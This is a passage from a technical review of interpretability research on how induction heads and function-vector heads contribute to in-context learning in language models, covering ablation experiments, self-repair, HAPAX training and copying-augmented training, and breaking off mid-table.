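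A two-layer model and a 13-billion-parameter model ended up with nearly the same token-loss difference, a result that "In-context Learning and Induction Heads" lists as an unexplained curiosity. The large model predicted better at every position, but it gained most of its advantage in the first ten tokens. Few-shot accuracy, by contrast, rises steeply with model size on many of the tasks that Wei and colleagues collected. Whatever makes large models better at few-shot tasks has little effect on the token-loss difference, so even if induction heads fully explained that measure, few-shot learning could remain largely unexplained.

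### Predicting when induction heads form

Later researchers have studied the timing directly. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models of 50 to 350 million parameters and also examined existing ones of up to 7 billion. They found that the number of training tokens N at which induction heads start to form depends on the batch size B (the number of texts in each update to the weights) and the length C of each text in tokens:

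N = e^13.26 × B^0.63 × C^0.38

This gives about 46 million tokens with 16 texts of 1,024 tokens per update, and about 410 million with 512 such texts. Predicted and observed values had a correlation of 0.986, and model size made no significant difference.

The formula may not carry over to other training set-ups. Olsson and colleagues trained their small models on about a million tokens per update, in texts of 8,192 tokens. For that set-up, the formula predicts the jump at roughly 0.4 billion tokens, but they saw it at 1 to 3 billion. One possible reason is that the formula has no term for the learning rate, which rose in those models until 1.5 billion tokens.

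If timing depends on training settings and not on model size, the agreement between Anthropic's models is weaker evidence than it looks. Models trained on the same data with similar settings would go through the change at the same point in training, and anything else that follows the same schedule would change then too. Olsson and colleagues trained each model only once, and all the models that shared a dataset saw the same texts in the same order. Their 34 models are therefore closer to one repeated observation than to 34 independent ones.

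Induction heads also need training text in which copying earlier tokens helps predict the next one. Aoyama and colleagues trained 60 models on generated text, varying how often a token recurred and how reliably the same token followed it. When 10% of tokens were recurrences, the same token had to follow about 37% of the time for induction heads to form. When only 1% were, it had to follow about 89% of the time.

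Other work explains why the heads form so suddenly. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What Needs to Go Right for an Induction Head?*, held selected internal activations fixed throughout training on artificial data. They identified three smaller circuits whose interaction produces the jump. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025), in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, derived a similar result mathematically for a simplified two-layer model. The model sees N pairs of items and labels and has to give the label of one item. Three quantities in its weights are enough to form an induction head, and the model learns them in a fixed order:

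1. The output stage learns to pass on whatever the second layer retrieves. Untrained attention averages over the whole context, which includes the right label, so even this helps slightly. The time it takes grows in proportion to N.
2. The second layer learns to attend to the label that belongs to the item in question. The signal for this is much weaker at first, and the time grows in proportion to N².
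3. The first layer learns to link each label to the item before it. With the other two parts in place, this happens quickly.

The circuit is of little use until its last part forms, so performance improves abruptly even though learning has been going on for some time. The result also implies that doubling the number of pairs makes the heads take about four times as long to form. Aoyama and colleagues found that longer texts made induction heads appear after fewer updates. They discuss a similar conflict with an earlier study of an artificial recall task, and suggest that longer natural texts provide more tokens and more repetition per update but also make the right match harder to find. In an artificial task, the added difficulty can outweigh those benefits.

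The type of attention also affects how suddenly a mechanism appears. In *Phase Transitions in Attention*, Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) analysed how a single layer learns the previous-token step as the amount of training data increases. The step appeared abruptly with standard attention, in which the weights sum to one, but developed gradually with a simplified linear form. Some of the suddenness therefore comes from the architecture, so a sudden jump does not by itself show that a model has acquired a broad new ability.

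These theories explain how the circuit forms, but they do not test whether it accounts for most in-context learning. Muşat and colleagues, for instance, define in-context learning as emerging in their model when the induction head is complete.

Fittschen, Messner and colleagues (2026), in *What Survives the Reset*, came closer to a causal test by giving models the circuit before training. They trained a 127-million-parameter model on English, then copied six of its heads (two previous-token and four induction heads) and its first layer into an otherwise random model. After training on 30 million words, the new model had 79% of the advantage it would have gained from starting with the whole trained network except its vocabulary-specific parts. With six random heads in place of the chosen ones, the figure was 37%. A circuit they built by hand, without copying any trained weights, gave the full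 advantage.

The hand-built version makes a shared cause less likely, because it included no other learned mechanisms. Its advantage also shrank as ordinary models formed their own induction heads, falling to about 1% after 300 million words. This is good evidence that induction heads improve prediction early in training, but Fittschen and colleagues measured only prediction of ordinary text, not in-context learning. The earlier HAPAX experiment was a more direct test, because it discouraged copying during training and checked whether few-shot learning still developed.

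### How later papers cited the hypothesis

Olsson and colleagues hedged their central claim with "might" and stated in the abstract that the evidence for larger models was correlational. Some later papers were also cautious. Singh and colleagues wrote that induction heads "may be critical" for in-context learning and called the timing an "interesting coincidence". D'Angelo and colleagues described induction heads as "believed to underlie" in-context learning, and Fittschen and colleagues noted only that the heads' formation coincides with gains in in-context learning.

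Others made the claim sound more settled. Muşat and colleagues wrote that the 2022 paper had traced "the majority" of transformers' in-context learning to induction heads. Aoyama and colleagues summarized its claim as the heads being "primarily responsible", though they added in a footnote that other researchers attribute few-shot learning to function-vector heads, whose output encodes the task that the examples demonstrate. Lavie and colleagues credited the paper with extensive evidence of a causal role "across scales", but its ablations covered only models with up to six layers.

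*Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* (2025) describes the earlier work as a study of induction heads "as the mechanism behind ICL", which omits that work's hedge. It also says the work studied models with one to three layers and no MLPs, leaving out the larger models, for which the evidence was weakest.

These seven papers are too few to establish a trend, and one of the most careful, by Fittschen and colleagues, is the most recent. The papers that dropped the hedge usually presented the claim as background, and their own findings about how induction heads form do not depend on it. But a reader who met the hypothesis only in their introductions could easily conclude that someone had confirmed it in large models. Confirming it required ablating induction heads in larger models and measuring few-shot accuracy as well as the token-loss difference.

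## Switching off parts of trained models

In 2024 and 2025, two teams switched off induction heads in larger models, measured few-shot accuracy directly, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. By then there was also a competing explanation of few-shot learning, because two other groups had found in 2023 that a model can condense the examples in a prompt into a single vector that represents the task.

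### Function vectors

Given "Apple → Red, Lime → Green, Corn →", a model should answer "Yellow". In *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023) tested whether the model extracts a rule from the examples before applying it to the new item. They replaced "Corn" with an unrelated word, "Plum", and saved the model's internal state at the final arrow in an intermediate layer. They then ran the model on "Corn →" without any examples and replaced the state at the arrow with the saved one.

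Across 18 simple tasks, seven models kept about 80–90% of their usual few-shot accuracy. With neither examples nor a saved state, they reached only 10–20%. The model computed the saved state without seeing "Corn", so the state cannot have contained the answer. The saved state could also override the examples in a prompt. When the examples showed the next letter of the alphabet but the inserted state came from a task about capital letters, the model gave the capital letter 77% of the time.

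Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced this kind of task information to particular attention heads. Their method has three steps:

1. For each head, average its output at the last token over many prompts that demonstrate one task, such as giving antonyms.
2. Shuffle the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer follow a rule and the model does much worse.
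3. Run the model on a shuffled prompt, replace one head's output with its average from step 1, and measure how much the probability of the correct answer rises.

The head's score on that prompt is

score = P(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − P(correct answer)

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.16, the score is 0.06. Todd and colleagues averaged the scores over prompts and tasks. The function-vector heads are the ones with the highest averages, and they picked ten of the 448 heads in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters. The function vector for a task is the sum of those heads' average outputs on that task.

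They then added the vector to the residual stream about a third of the way through the model. On six tasks, GPT-J's accuracy rose from 39% to 91% on shuffled prompts and from 6% to 58% on prompts without examples. These figures cover only questions that the model could already answer with ten proper examples. The vector also worked in ordinary sentences. GPT-J almost never completed "When I think of the word 'x', it usually means" with the antonym of x, but it did so 68% of the time with the antonym vector added. Adding the vector in late layers had much less effect, so the vector seems to trigger later computation instead of supplying the answer.

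These experiments show that a function vector is often enough to make a model do a simple task, but not that the model needs function-vector heads when it has a normal prompt. Todd and colleagues wrote that function vectors were "not yet a complete accounting" of in-context learning.

### Ablating induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ablated induction heads in Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They ranked every head by prefix matching on repeated random tokens and replaced the outputs of the top 1% or 3% with averages. As a control, they ablated the same number of randomly chosen heads from the same layers.

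In one set of tasks, the model had to label short strings of letters "Foo" if they followed a pattern, such as Q A Q A, and "Bar" if they did not. In another, it labelled pairs of words by category, for example "Foo" for a fruit and an animal. Guessing would give 50%. With ten examples, Llama-3-8B scored as follows:

| Heads ablated | Repeated letters | Recursive letters | Word pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
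| None | 91.3% | 91.5% | 99.4% |
| Top 1% for induction | 59.7% | 67.9% | 96.2% |
| Random 1% | 85.9% | 86.5% | 99.3% |
| Top 3% for induction | 51.5% | 52.9% | 69.4% |
| Random 3% | 79.7% | 84.6% | 98.3% |

The drops on the letter tasks are striking because 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads is only about ten. On a test of whether sentences are subjective, the same ablation removed 64% of the benefit of examples, while ablating random heads removed 12%. The effects in InternLM2-20B were similar but usually smaller, and a few tasks in each model did not fit the pattern.

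Crosbie and Shutova also left the heads in place but blocked each token from attending to the tokens that had followed similar ones earlier. In Llama-3-8B this hurt performance nearly as much as removing the top 1% of heads, and in InternLM2-20B it hurt more. The heads therefore depend on attending to those tokens. But the experiment does not distinguish induction heads from function-vector heads. At the final colon of a few-shot prompt, the tokens that followed earlier colons are the example answers, and Todd and colleagues found that function-vector heads mostly attend to example answers too.

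### Ablating one type and sparing the other

Yin and Steinhardt (2025) directly compared induction heads with function-vector heads in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* They used 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters: seven from the Pythia family, four versions of GPT-2, and Llama 2. They scored every head for induction and, using 26 tasks, for its contribution to function vectors. For each type, they ablated the highest-scoring 1% to 20% of a model's heads by replacing their outputs with averages. They then measured few-shot accuracy on 19 other tasks, using 100 prompts per task with ten examples in each. As a control, they ablated random heads.

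In the first round, ablating function-vector heads reduced accuracy more than ablating induction heads, especially in the larger models. Ablating induction heads still reduced accuracy more than ablating random heads, and the gap between function-vector and induction heads closed as the number of ablated heads grew.

That convergence could be misleading because the two scores are correlated. Function-vector heads typically fall around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, although the top 2% of heads for each score had no heads in common in seven of the 12 models and overlapped by only 5–15% in the other five. In Pythia 6.9B, which has 1,024 heads, ablating the top 10% for induction removes about 100 heads, probably including many of the roughly 20 heads in the top 2% for function vectors. A researcher who saw accuracy fall could then wrongly attribute the whole drop to induction.

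Yin and Steinhardt therefore repeated the experiment with a method they call exclusion. When ablating induction heads, they skipped any head in the top 2% for function vectors and took the next one in the ranking, and they did the reverse when ablating function-vector heads. In models with more than a billion parameters, ablating induction heads now reduced few-shot accuracy about as much as ablating random heads. Ablating function-vector heads still reduced it greatly, and the difference between the two kinds of head grew with model size.

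The pattern was different for the token-loss difference, the measure Olsson and colleagues had used. In models with more than 345 million parameters, ablating induction heads affected it more than ablating function-vector heads, although this gap shrank in larger models. In the smallest models, ablating either type did not have much more effect than ablating random heads.

The way heads are selected biases the comparison toward function-vector heads. A head scores high as a function-vector head if it helps a model answer few-shot questions, and the test then measures whether the model answers fewer of them correctly without it. Induction heads are selected by how they attend to random tokens, which has no built-in connection to the test. Scoring and testing on separate tasks prevents the selection from being tailored to particular tasks, but it doesn't remove this advantage. The result for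 induction heads is less open to this objection, because removing a mechanism responsible for most few-shot learning should hurt performance more than removing random heads, however researchers identify the mechanism.

### Why the two studies disagree

Yin and Steinhardt give three reasons for the conflict with earlier work. They consider the choice of measure the most important, since the token-loss difference does not track few-shot accuracy closely. They also point out that earlier ablations did not control for the correlation between the two types of head, and that some earlier evidence came from small models. In their own smallest model, with 70 million parameters, the two types had similar effects on few-shot accuracy.

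These reasons explain the disagreement with Olsson and colleagues well, but only the correlation between head types can apply to Crosbie and Shutova, because they measured few-shot accuracy in models larger than any that Yin and Steinhardt tested. Crosbie and Shutova ranked heads by prefix matching alone, so some of the heads they removed may also have carried function vectors. But they removed at most 3% of heads, and the two types overlapped little at that level in Yin and Steinhardt's models, so the correlation may not explain the whole effect.

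The choice of tasks could explain some of the rest. In Crosbie and Shutova's tests, the correct answer is always a label such as "Foo" or "Yes" that already appears in the examples, so a head that finds and copies tokens can supply it. In many tasks from the function-vector studies, such as giving a word's antonym or French translation, the answer does not appear in the prompt.

Other work on artificial patterns gives mixed support for this idea. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters fell to chance on invented token sequences when researchers ablated all the models' induction heads. A 3-billion-parameter model did much worse but stayed above chance, and ablating random heads had little effect on any of the models. But *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in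 In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that ablating three induction heads improved performance on letter patterns like Crosbie and Shutova's. That experiment set the heads' attention weights to zero instead of substituting average outputs, which may account for part of the difference.

### Could self-repair hide the role of induction heads?

Self-repair, in which other parts of a model compensate for an ablated one, could have distorted these experiments. Known examples include GPT-2 small's backup name movers and the "hydra effect" that McGrath and colleagues described. If function-vector heads took over when induction heads were ablated, Yin and Steinhardt's experiments would underestimate what induction heads normally do.

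Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured the effect by comparing two quantities. The direct effect is how much a head's own output adds to the logit of the correct token. The other quantity is how much that logit changes when they ablate the head and let later components respond:

self-repair = change in the logit − change in the head's direct effect

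If a head adds 0.5 to the correct logit but ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the 0.3 difference is called self-repair. Rushing and Nanda found self-repair in several model families when they ablated single heads on ordinary text. It was usually incomplete, and it varied so much between tokens that they doubted it had a single explanation.

Some of it comes from backup components. In July 2026, *Conditional Co-Ablation* examined the eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small. Scores from ablating one head at a time ranked a backup head above an ordinary one only 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Removing the three main name movers first raised this to 94%. Ablating heads one by one can therefore miss a backup almost entirely.

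Self-repair can also come from rescaling or erasure, neither of which involves another component taking over. A model rescales its residual stream before computing logits, so removing one head's output can shrink the stream and cause the model to amplify everything else. Rushing and Nanda estimated, very roughly, that this accounts for 30% of the repair. In erasure, a later component partly cancels an earlier one. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. Without the head, the neuron has nothing to cancel, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues found that late MLP layers often work this way, lowering the probability of the model's preferred answer.

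Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much apparent compensation has this form. They varied the strength λ of a signal inside four models that were judging whether statements were true. At λ = 1 the signal had its normal value, at 0 they had removed it, and at −1 it had the value for the opposite answer. They found that a later component's contribution E to the answer was close to a straight line:

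E(λ) = a + γλ

If a is 1 and γ is −3, the component contributes −2 in the intact model and +1 after the signal is gone. The component follows the same rule in both cases, even though it looks like a backup that has switched on. Of the 81 later components tested, 68 responded reliably to the signal, and 52 of those opposed it. In GPT-2 small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach followed the same rule, and all seven opposed the signal. The evidence covers only one true-or-false task and the GPT-2 name task, so the rule may not describe self-repair in general.

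When a backup takes over the work of an ablated head, the small drop understates how much the head was doing. The small drop is accurate if the repair comes from erasure, because the head's net contribution was already small.

There are several reasons to doubt that self-repair explains Yin and Steinhardt's result. They removed up to a fifth of all heads at once, which leaves few spare induction heads to take over. Ablating the heads also visibly changed the token-loss difference in the mid-sized and larger models, so those models did not fully compensate on every measure. Rushing and Nanda reported, though only anecdotally, that models do not seem to compensate for ablated induction heads.

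Self-repair is a more plausible explanation because exclusion leaves intact the main function-vector heads, which may be best placed to compensate. Few-shot accuracy also counts an answer as fully correct as long as the right token ranks first, so even incomplete repair could hide a substantial loss. A joint ablation would help settle this. If removing induction heads lowers accuracy by 2 points, removing function-vector heads lowers it by 40, and removing both lowers it by 60, then induction heads can do work that the function-vector heads normally make unnecessary.

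The other half of the finding is that accuracy dropped sharply when Yin and Steinhardt ablated function-vector heads. Self-repair does not weaken this result, because it could not have caused the drop.

### Heads that change roles or combine them

The two types of head are also connected through training. Yin and Steinhardt examined eight snapshots of each Pythia model. Induction heads appeared at about step 1,000 of 143,000, while function-vector heads appeared around step 16,000 and strengthened gradually. Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early on, which fell as their function-vector scores rose, but no head changed in the other direction.

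Few-shot accuracy began to rise at about the same time as induction heads formed, long before function-vector heads were strong. Function vectors therefore cannot easily explain the first gains, even if they matter more in the finished model. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may help models develop the more complex function-vector mechanism. Alternatively, function-vector heads may combine induction with something else, so that their induction scores fall as they take on more functions. They think this less likely because ablating function-vector heads with low induction scores still greatly harms performance. But their preferred account does not explain function-vector heads that never had high induction scores. Testing whether the early induction stage is necessary also requires experiments that change the training, because snapshots of the model during training cannot show this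 alone.

Some heads perform a kind of induction that the usual test would not detect. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two examples of a pattern such as ABA or ABB, made from arbitrary tokens, and asked it to complete a third. The model was right 95% of the time. Because each example used different tokens, it could not succeed by finding an earlier copy of the current token.

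They propose that the model solves the task in three stages:

1. "Symbol abstraction heads" in early layers compare the tokens within each example and mark which role each one plays, A or B.
2. "Symbolic induction heads" in middle layers look back at the earlier examples and predict which role comes next.
3. "Retrieval heads" in later layers find the token that plays this role in the current example.

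To find the heads in the first two stages, Yang and colleagues built pairs of prompts where the same token played role A in one prompt and role B in the other. They then copied a head's output from one prompt to the other. If the model switched to the answer the other rule would give, the head carried information about the role. For retrieval heads, they kept the rule the same and swapped the tokens.

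The symbolic heads apply the induction procedure to roles instead of tokens. Like a function vector, their output carries abstract information about what the examples have in common. Yang and colleagues report that these heads are distinct from standard induction heads, so an experiment that selects heads by their attention to repeated random tokens would probably leave many of them active. Yin and Steinhardt's result is therefore evidence against token-level induction as the main source of few-shot learning in larger models, but not necessarily against induction in the broader sense that includes roles.

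*Function Induction and Task Generalization* (2025) found another intermediate case using examples of "off-by-one addition", where every sum is one too high. In several models, a group of heads added the extra "+1" at the equals sign, with each head supplying a different part. The wiring resembled an induction circuit, but the heads passed on a function instead of a token. None of them were among the function-vector heads found by Todd and colleagues' method, though they did much the same job.

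### The next single-mechanism explanation?

Function vectors could easily become the new single explanation of in-context learning (ICL). Yin and Steinhardt's abstract already refers to the mechanism that "ultimately drives ICL", though they present this as speculation and later ask whether additional mechanisms might give a more complete account. Their experiments support a narrower claim, that function-vector heads matter much more than standard induction heads for few-shot accuracy on fairly simple tasks in models of roughly 1 to 7 billion parameters.

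The function-vector explanation is also less complete than the one for induction heads, which identifies the steps of an algorithm. The term "function-vector head" describes only what a head's output does. Hendel and colleagues acknowledged that they had not explained how a model forms or uses its task vector.

*How Few-Shot Examples Add Up* (2026) begins to fill this gap. It reports that the vector from a prompt with several examples is close to a sum of parts, one for each example, and that attention gives more weight to the examples that best identify the task. This partly merges the rival accounts, because the model selects information from earlier tokens, as in induction, and combines it into a representation of the task. But the evidence comes from simple word-mapping tasks and depends on the usual method of finding function-vector heads.

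Other studies have found limits. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) also treated the vector as a weighted sum of examples, and correctly predicted that a single vector would fail on "high-rank" mappings, which are too complex for it to represent. In *Just-in-time and distributed task representations in language models* (2025), function vectors were effective almost only at the colon just before an answer, and in Google's Gemma 3 models the researchers could not get them to work without examples. Similarly, Yin and Steinhardt found that adding the vector to shuffled prompts restored most of the lost accuracy in their other models, but not in Pythia 2.8B.

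The relative importance of induction heads and function-vector heads can also depend on how developers build a model. *How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (Kapl, Maile and colleagues, 2026) compared three models trained on the same 100 billion tokens: an ordinary 36-layer transformer, one that started shallow and grew by duplicating layers during training, and one that ran its data through a single block of layers twice. Ablating the heads that ranked highest for induction reduced few-shot performance more in the grown and looped models than in the ordinary one. Function-vector heads remained important, but the grown and looped models relied more on induction than Yin and Steinhardt's results for standard transformers would suggest.

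## Retraining with less copying

Olsson and colleagues' hypothesis includes the claim that models acquire in-context learning in general when they acquire copying. Yin and Steinhardt raised a related possibility, that induction heads help function-vector heads to form. Ablating a finished model cannot test either idea, because few-shot accuracy might survive the loss of induction heads at the end of training even if the model could never have developed it without them. To test them, researchers have to train a model in which copying develops late, weakly or not at all.

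Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) ran this experiment in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, using a training method called HAPAX. The name comes from *hapax legomenon*, a word that occurs only once in a text. The paper's original title was *In-Context Learning Without Copying*. The later title fits the results better because the method weakens copying but does not eliminate it.

### Removing the reward for copying

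HAPAX changes which tokens count towards the training loss. The model still reads the whole text, but whenever two neighbouring tokens repeat an earlier pair, its prediction of the second one doesn't count. In symbols, the loss leaves out position j if there is an earlier position i where

(xᵢ₋₁, xᵢ) = (xⱼ₋₁, xⱼ)

Take the sentence "The old cat watched the old dog chase the old cat", treating each word as one token and ignoring capitals. The first four words all count. The rest work out as follows:

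| Word | Pair it completes | Counts towards the loss? |
|---|---|---|
| the | "watched the" (new) | Yes |
| old | "the old" (repeated) | No |
| dog | "old dog" (new) | Yes |
| chase | "dog chase" (new) | Yes |
| the | "chase the" (new) | Yes |
| old | "the old" (repeated) | No |
| cat | "old cat" (repeated) | No |

An induction head could have predicted all three of the words that HAPAX leaves out of the loss. It would also have predicted "cat" where the sentence has "dog", and the loss still includes that mistake. HAPAX therefore penalizes incorrect copying without rewarding correct copying, so it probably teaches models to avoid repetition, which affects some of the results below.

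Şahin and colleagues trained two models with a billion parameters each on the same 41.7 billion tokens, one normally and one with HAPAX. The HAPAX rule removed 13.2 billion of those tokens (31.7%) from the loss.

They had first tried to suppress induction heads directly, without success. When they added a penalty for the heads' typical attention pattern, the model learned to collect the same information from a neighbouring position and went on copying. Resetting the weights of any head that began to look like an induction head left a smaller model with about three times as many as usual. Training tends to produce copying in one form or another as long as copying lowers the loss.

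### How much copying remained

To measure copying, Şahin and colleagues gave the models 25 random tokens, then repeated the sequence and had them predict its last token. By the end of training, the HAPAX model's accuracy was 66% lower than the normal model's.

The drop might have come from training on fewer tokens. To test this, a third model, the control, ignored just as many positions in each text, chosen at random. After 5,000 steps, the normal model scored 93.7% on the repetition test, the control 93.5% and the HAPAX model 13.3%, so the choice of positions made the difference. Training of the control stopped there, about a quarter of the way through the full run of 19,900 steps, so it can't show how ignoring a third of the tokens affects few-shot accuracy by the end.

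These figures also imply that the HAPAX model's copying improved later in training, from 13% to roughly 30%. Some of its heads still attended to the right token. In the normal model, 12 of 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, most of them suddenly, while in the HAPAX model only one did, and gradually. Of the ten HAPAX heads with the highest scores, six made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the normal model.

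A very small model can come closer to having no induction heads. In *Patterning*, Wang and Murfet (2026) trained a two-layer model with three million parameters and varied the loss weight on tokens that complete repeated patterns. With a weight of zero, induction heads almost never formed across four runs. With four times the normal weight, they formed sooner, and often three formed instead of one or two. Wang and Murfet did not test few-shot learning, so HAPAX is more informative on that question.

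### Answers inside and outside the prompt

Todd and colleagues had divided few-shot tasks into two types. In an extractive task, the answer is in the prompt, as when the model has to pick the first word from a list. In an abstractive task, the model has to supply the answer itself. For example, it should continue "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" with "Cairo".

As expected, HAPAX damaged extractive performance. Accuracy at choosing the first of three items fell from 95% to 19%, which is worse than picking at random. The HAPAX model did significantly better on only one of the 28 extractive tasks.

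The main test used 34 abstractive tasks with five examples in each prompt. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers. One asks which instrument a musician plays, for instance, and has just four, so the right answer often turns up among the examples and a model can get it by copying. Şahin and colleagues therefore scored the models twice, once with ordinary prompts and once with the target answer kept out of the examples. The table gives average accuracy in per cent:

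| Tasks | Normal model, ordinary prompts | HAPAX, ordinary prompts | Normal model, target kept out | HAPAX, target kept out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters and spelling (8) | 28.6 | 27.3 | 25.7 | 31.7 |
| Word forms and meanings (4) | 30.3 | 39.8 | 30.3 | 39.9 |
| Factual knowledge (11) | 18.1 | 18.8 | 12.4 | 21.4 |
| Translation (8) | 4.3 | 6.1 | 4.3 | 6.1 |
| Whole sentences or passages (3) | 39.2 | 9.4 | 4.7 | 18.1 |
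| All 34 | 20.6 | 19.5 | 15.1 | 22.1 |

With ordinary prompts, the two models had nearly the same average. If models had to master copying before learning abstractive tasks, the HAPAX model should have done far worse.

The two models have similar averages, but the HAPAX model was only about a quarter as accurate as the normal model on the three tasks in the fifth row, which are sorting news stories by topic, judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions. Without these tasks, the HAPAX model would be slightly ahead, at about 20.4% to 18.8%, but classifying text from a few labelled examples is one of the most familiar uses of few-shot prompting. The three tasks are only loosely abstractive, because the labels usually appear in the examples, as they did in Crosbie and Shutova's "Foo" and "Bar" tasks.

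Keeping the target out of the examples makes HAPAX look better than it probably is. In the sentiment task the answer is either "positive" or "negative", so if the right answer is missing, all five examples must show the wrong one. A model that copies will then fail, while one that avoids repetition can succeed without understanding the sentence. This shows in a larger HAPAX model with 2.8 billion parameters, which scored 87% on sentiment when the right label was missing but only 29% with ordinary prompts, well below the 50% expected from guessing between the two labels. The overall lead of 22.1% to 15.1% is therefore weak evidence that HAPAX improves few-shot learning, but it does support Şahin and colleagues' more limited point that copying accounts for some of the normal model's score on ordinary prompts.

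The second and fourth rows are a fairer comparison because keeping the target out hardly changes them. The HAPAX model scored higher on both, with 78% against 55% on past tenses and 77% against 64% on plurals. Part of this lead may come from fewer copying mistakes. Both models scored so low on translation that we can learn little from the difference.

### Further runs and a stricter version

The main results come from one run per method. Şahin and colleagues trained two more pairs of models for 18,000 steps, using other seeds, different hardware and a different numerical precision. Eight and nine heads passed the 80% mark for prefix matching in the two normal models, compared with one and two in the HAPAX models. With the target kept out, all four models scored below 3% on the abstractive tasks until about step 3,000 and then improved together.

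In the normal models, the token-loss difference had peaked by step 1,600, well before abstractive accuracy began to rise. This delay does not support the idea that copying and abstractive learning appear together, although exact-match scoring may have hidden some earlier progress.

The results were similar for the 2.8-billion-parameter models. With ordinary prompts, HAPAX averaged 25.2% and normal training averaged 23.0%. With the target kept out of the prompt, the averages were 30.3% and 18.4%. HAPAX still did much worse than normal training on whole sentences and passages with ordinary prompts, scoring 23.2% against 41.2%.

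A stricter version of HAPAX gave less favourable results. It also ignores pairs that resemble an earlier pair, such as those that differ by a leading space, and so leaves 52.5% of tokens out of the loss. Copying accuracy fell by 89% relative to the normal model, but average abstractive accuracy with ordinary prompts also fell, to 10.9%, about half the normal figure. Şahin and colleagues point out that the stricter rule also discards useful training that has nothing to do with copying. Alternatively, the copying that remained in the main HAPAX model may have been helping it. A control that ignored 52.5% of tokens at random would help separate the two explanations, but the only random control ignored the same share of tokens as the milder rule. Still, the stricter model did better than the normal one at translation (7.9% against 4.3%) and about as well at naming capital cities (29.1% against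 29.6%), so a few abstractive abilities need very little copying.

### Did the model find another route?

A model trained with less copying might learn the same tasks differently from ordinary models. This would be a kind of self-repair that happens during training instead of after an ablation.

When Şahin and colleagues ablated the two strongest previous-token heads in the normal model, accuracy fell nearly to zero. The HAPAX model lost less, and the stricter version less still. The normal model therefore seems to depend more on previous-token heads, which are half of the induction circuit, than the HAPAX models do. But function-vector heads formed in both models, and ablating them hurt abstractive accuracy more than ablating the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores. Both models therefore seem to use much the same mechanisms for abstractive tasks.

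HAPAX is thus strong evidence that abstractive few-shot learning doesn't require a sudden gain in copying first, at least in models of one to three billion parameters and on simple tasks. It doesn't settle whether induction heads help ordinary models learn these tasks, since they could often help without being necessary.

### Re-reading the token-loss difference

The same models help explain what the original measure of in-context learning captures. In the normal model, the token-loss difference rose suddenly early in training, as it had for Olsson and colleagues. In the HAPAX models it never jumped, and in the additional runs it stayed near zero until about step 1,800 and then became negative. The models were then predicting the 500th token worse than the 50th, probably because later tokens more often complete a repeated pair, which HAPAX models are not trained to predict.

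Şahin and colleagues then recalculated the measure using only texts in which copying could predict neither the 50th nor the 500th token. The normal model's sudden jump disappeared, and its scores were statistically indistinguishable from the HAPAX model's. Both models still gained from context, but gradually.

The jump that first linked induction heads to in-context learning was therefore mostly a jump in copying. This makes the original finding more secure in one way, since heads that copy should improve the prediction of repeated text. But there is much less reason to extend the finding to few-shot learning in general, because the HAPAX models learned abstractive tasks even though the token-loss difference got worse.

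The distinction matters for *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026), a more recent study that reaches the opposite conclusion. Chen and colleagues estimated how much each training text contributed to the formation of induction heads in four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. The most influential texts were highly repetitive, including LaTeX, XML and strings of gibberish. Removing up to 10% of the texts, chosen for their influence, made induction heads form later, and duplicating them made the heads form earlier. Removing or duplicating random texts had little effect. In-context learning rose and fell along with the heads, which Chen and colleagues call direct causal evidence of a link between the two.

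Chen and colleagues' experiment shows that the training texts had a causal effect, but they measured in-context learning by comparing the loss on the 500th token with the average over the first 50. This is a version of the token-loss difference, and anything that made the models better at copying would probably improve it. A shared cause is also possible, since repetitive texts could train both induction heads and other forms of repetition, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that hidden factors of this kind may remain. Their result is consistent with HAPAX if we read it as evidence about copying.

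### Giving models extra practice at copying

The opposite intervention is to train copying more. If induction heads drive few-shot learning, models with stronger ones might be expected to do better. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with four training mixtures:

- Natural text only.
- Natural text plus forward-copy snippets, each consisting of 20 random tokens followed by the same 20 in the same order.
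- Natural text plus backward-copy snippets, in which the second 20 tokens are in reverse order.
- Natural text plus an even mix of the two kinds of snippet.

At the start of training, each natural text had a 50% chance of following a snippet, and that chance fell steadily to zero by the end. Sabry and Belz trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters on each mixture, with three seeds. Models of the same size had the same number of updates and the same amount of computation.

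On 14 standard benchmarks with three examples per prompt, the mixtures made almost no difference. At a billion parameters, the averages ranged from 23.6% to 24.3%. Many of these scores were close to chance, so the benchmarks could hardly have revealed a benefit. The second set of tests consisted of 19 simple tasks from Todd and colleagues' collection, with ten examples each:

| Training mixture | 0.13 billion | 0.5 billion | 1 billion |
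|---|---|---|---|
| Natural text only | 5.3% | 9.6% | 20.0% |
| Forward copying | 4.1% | 7.8% | 15.2% |
| Backward copying | 3.8% | 8.4% | 14.7% |
| Both | 5.2% | 10.4% | 14.9% |

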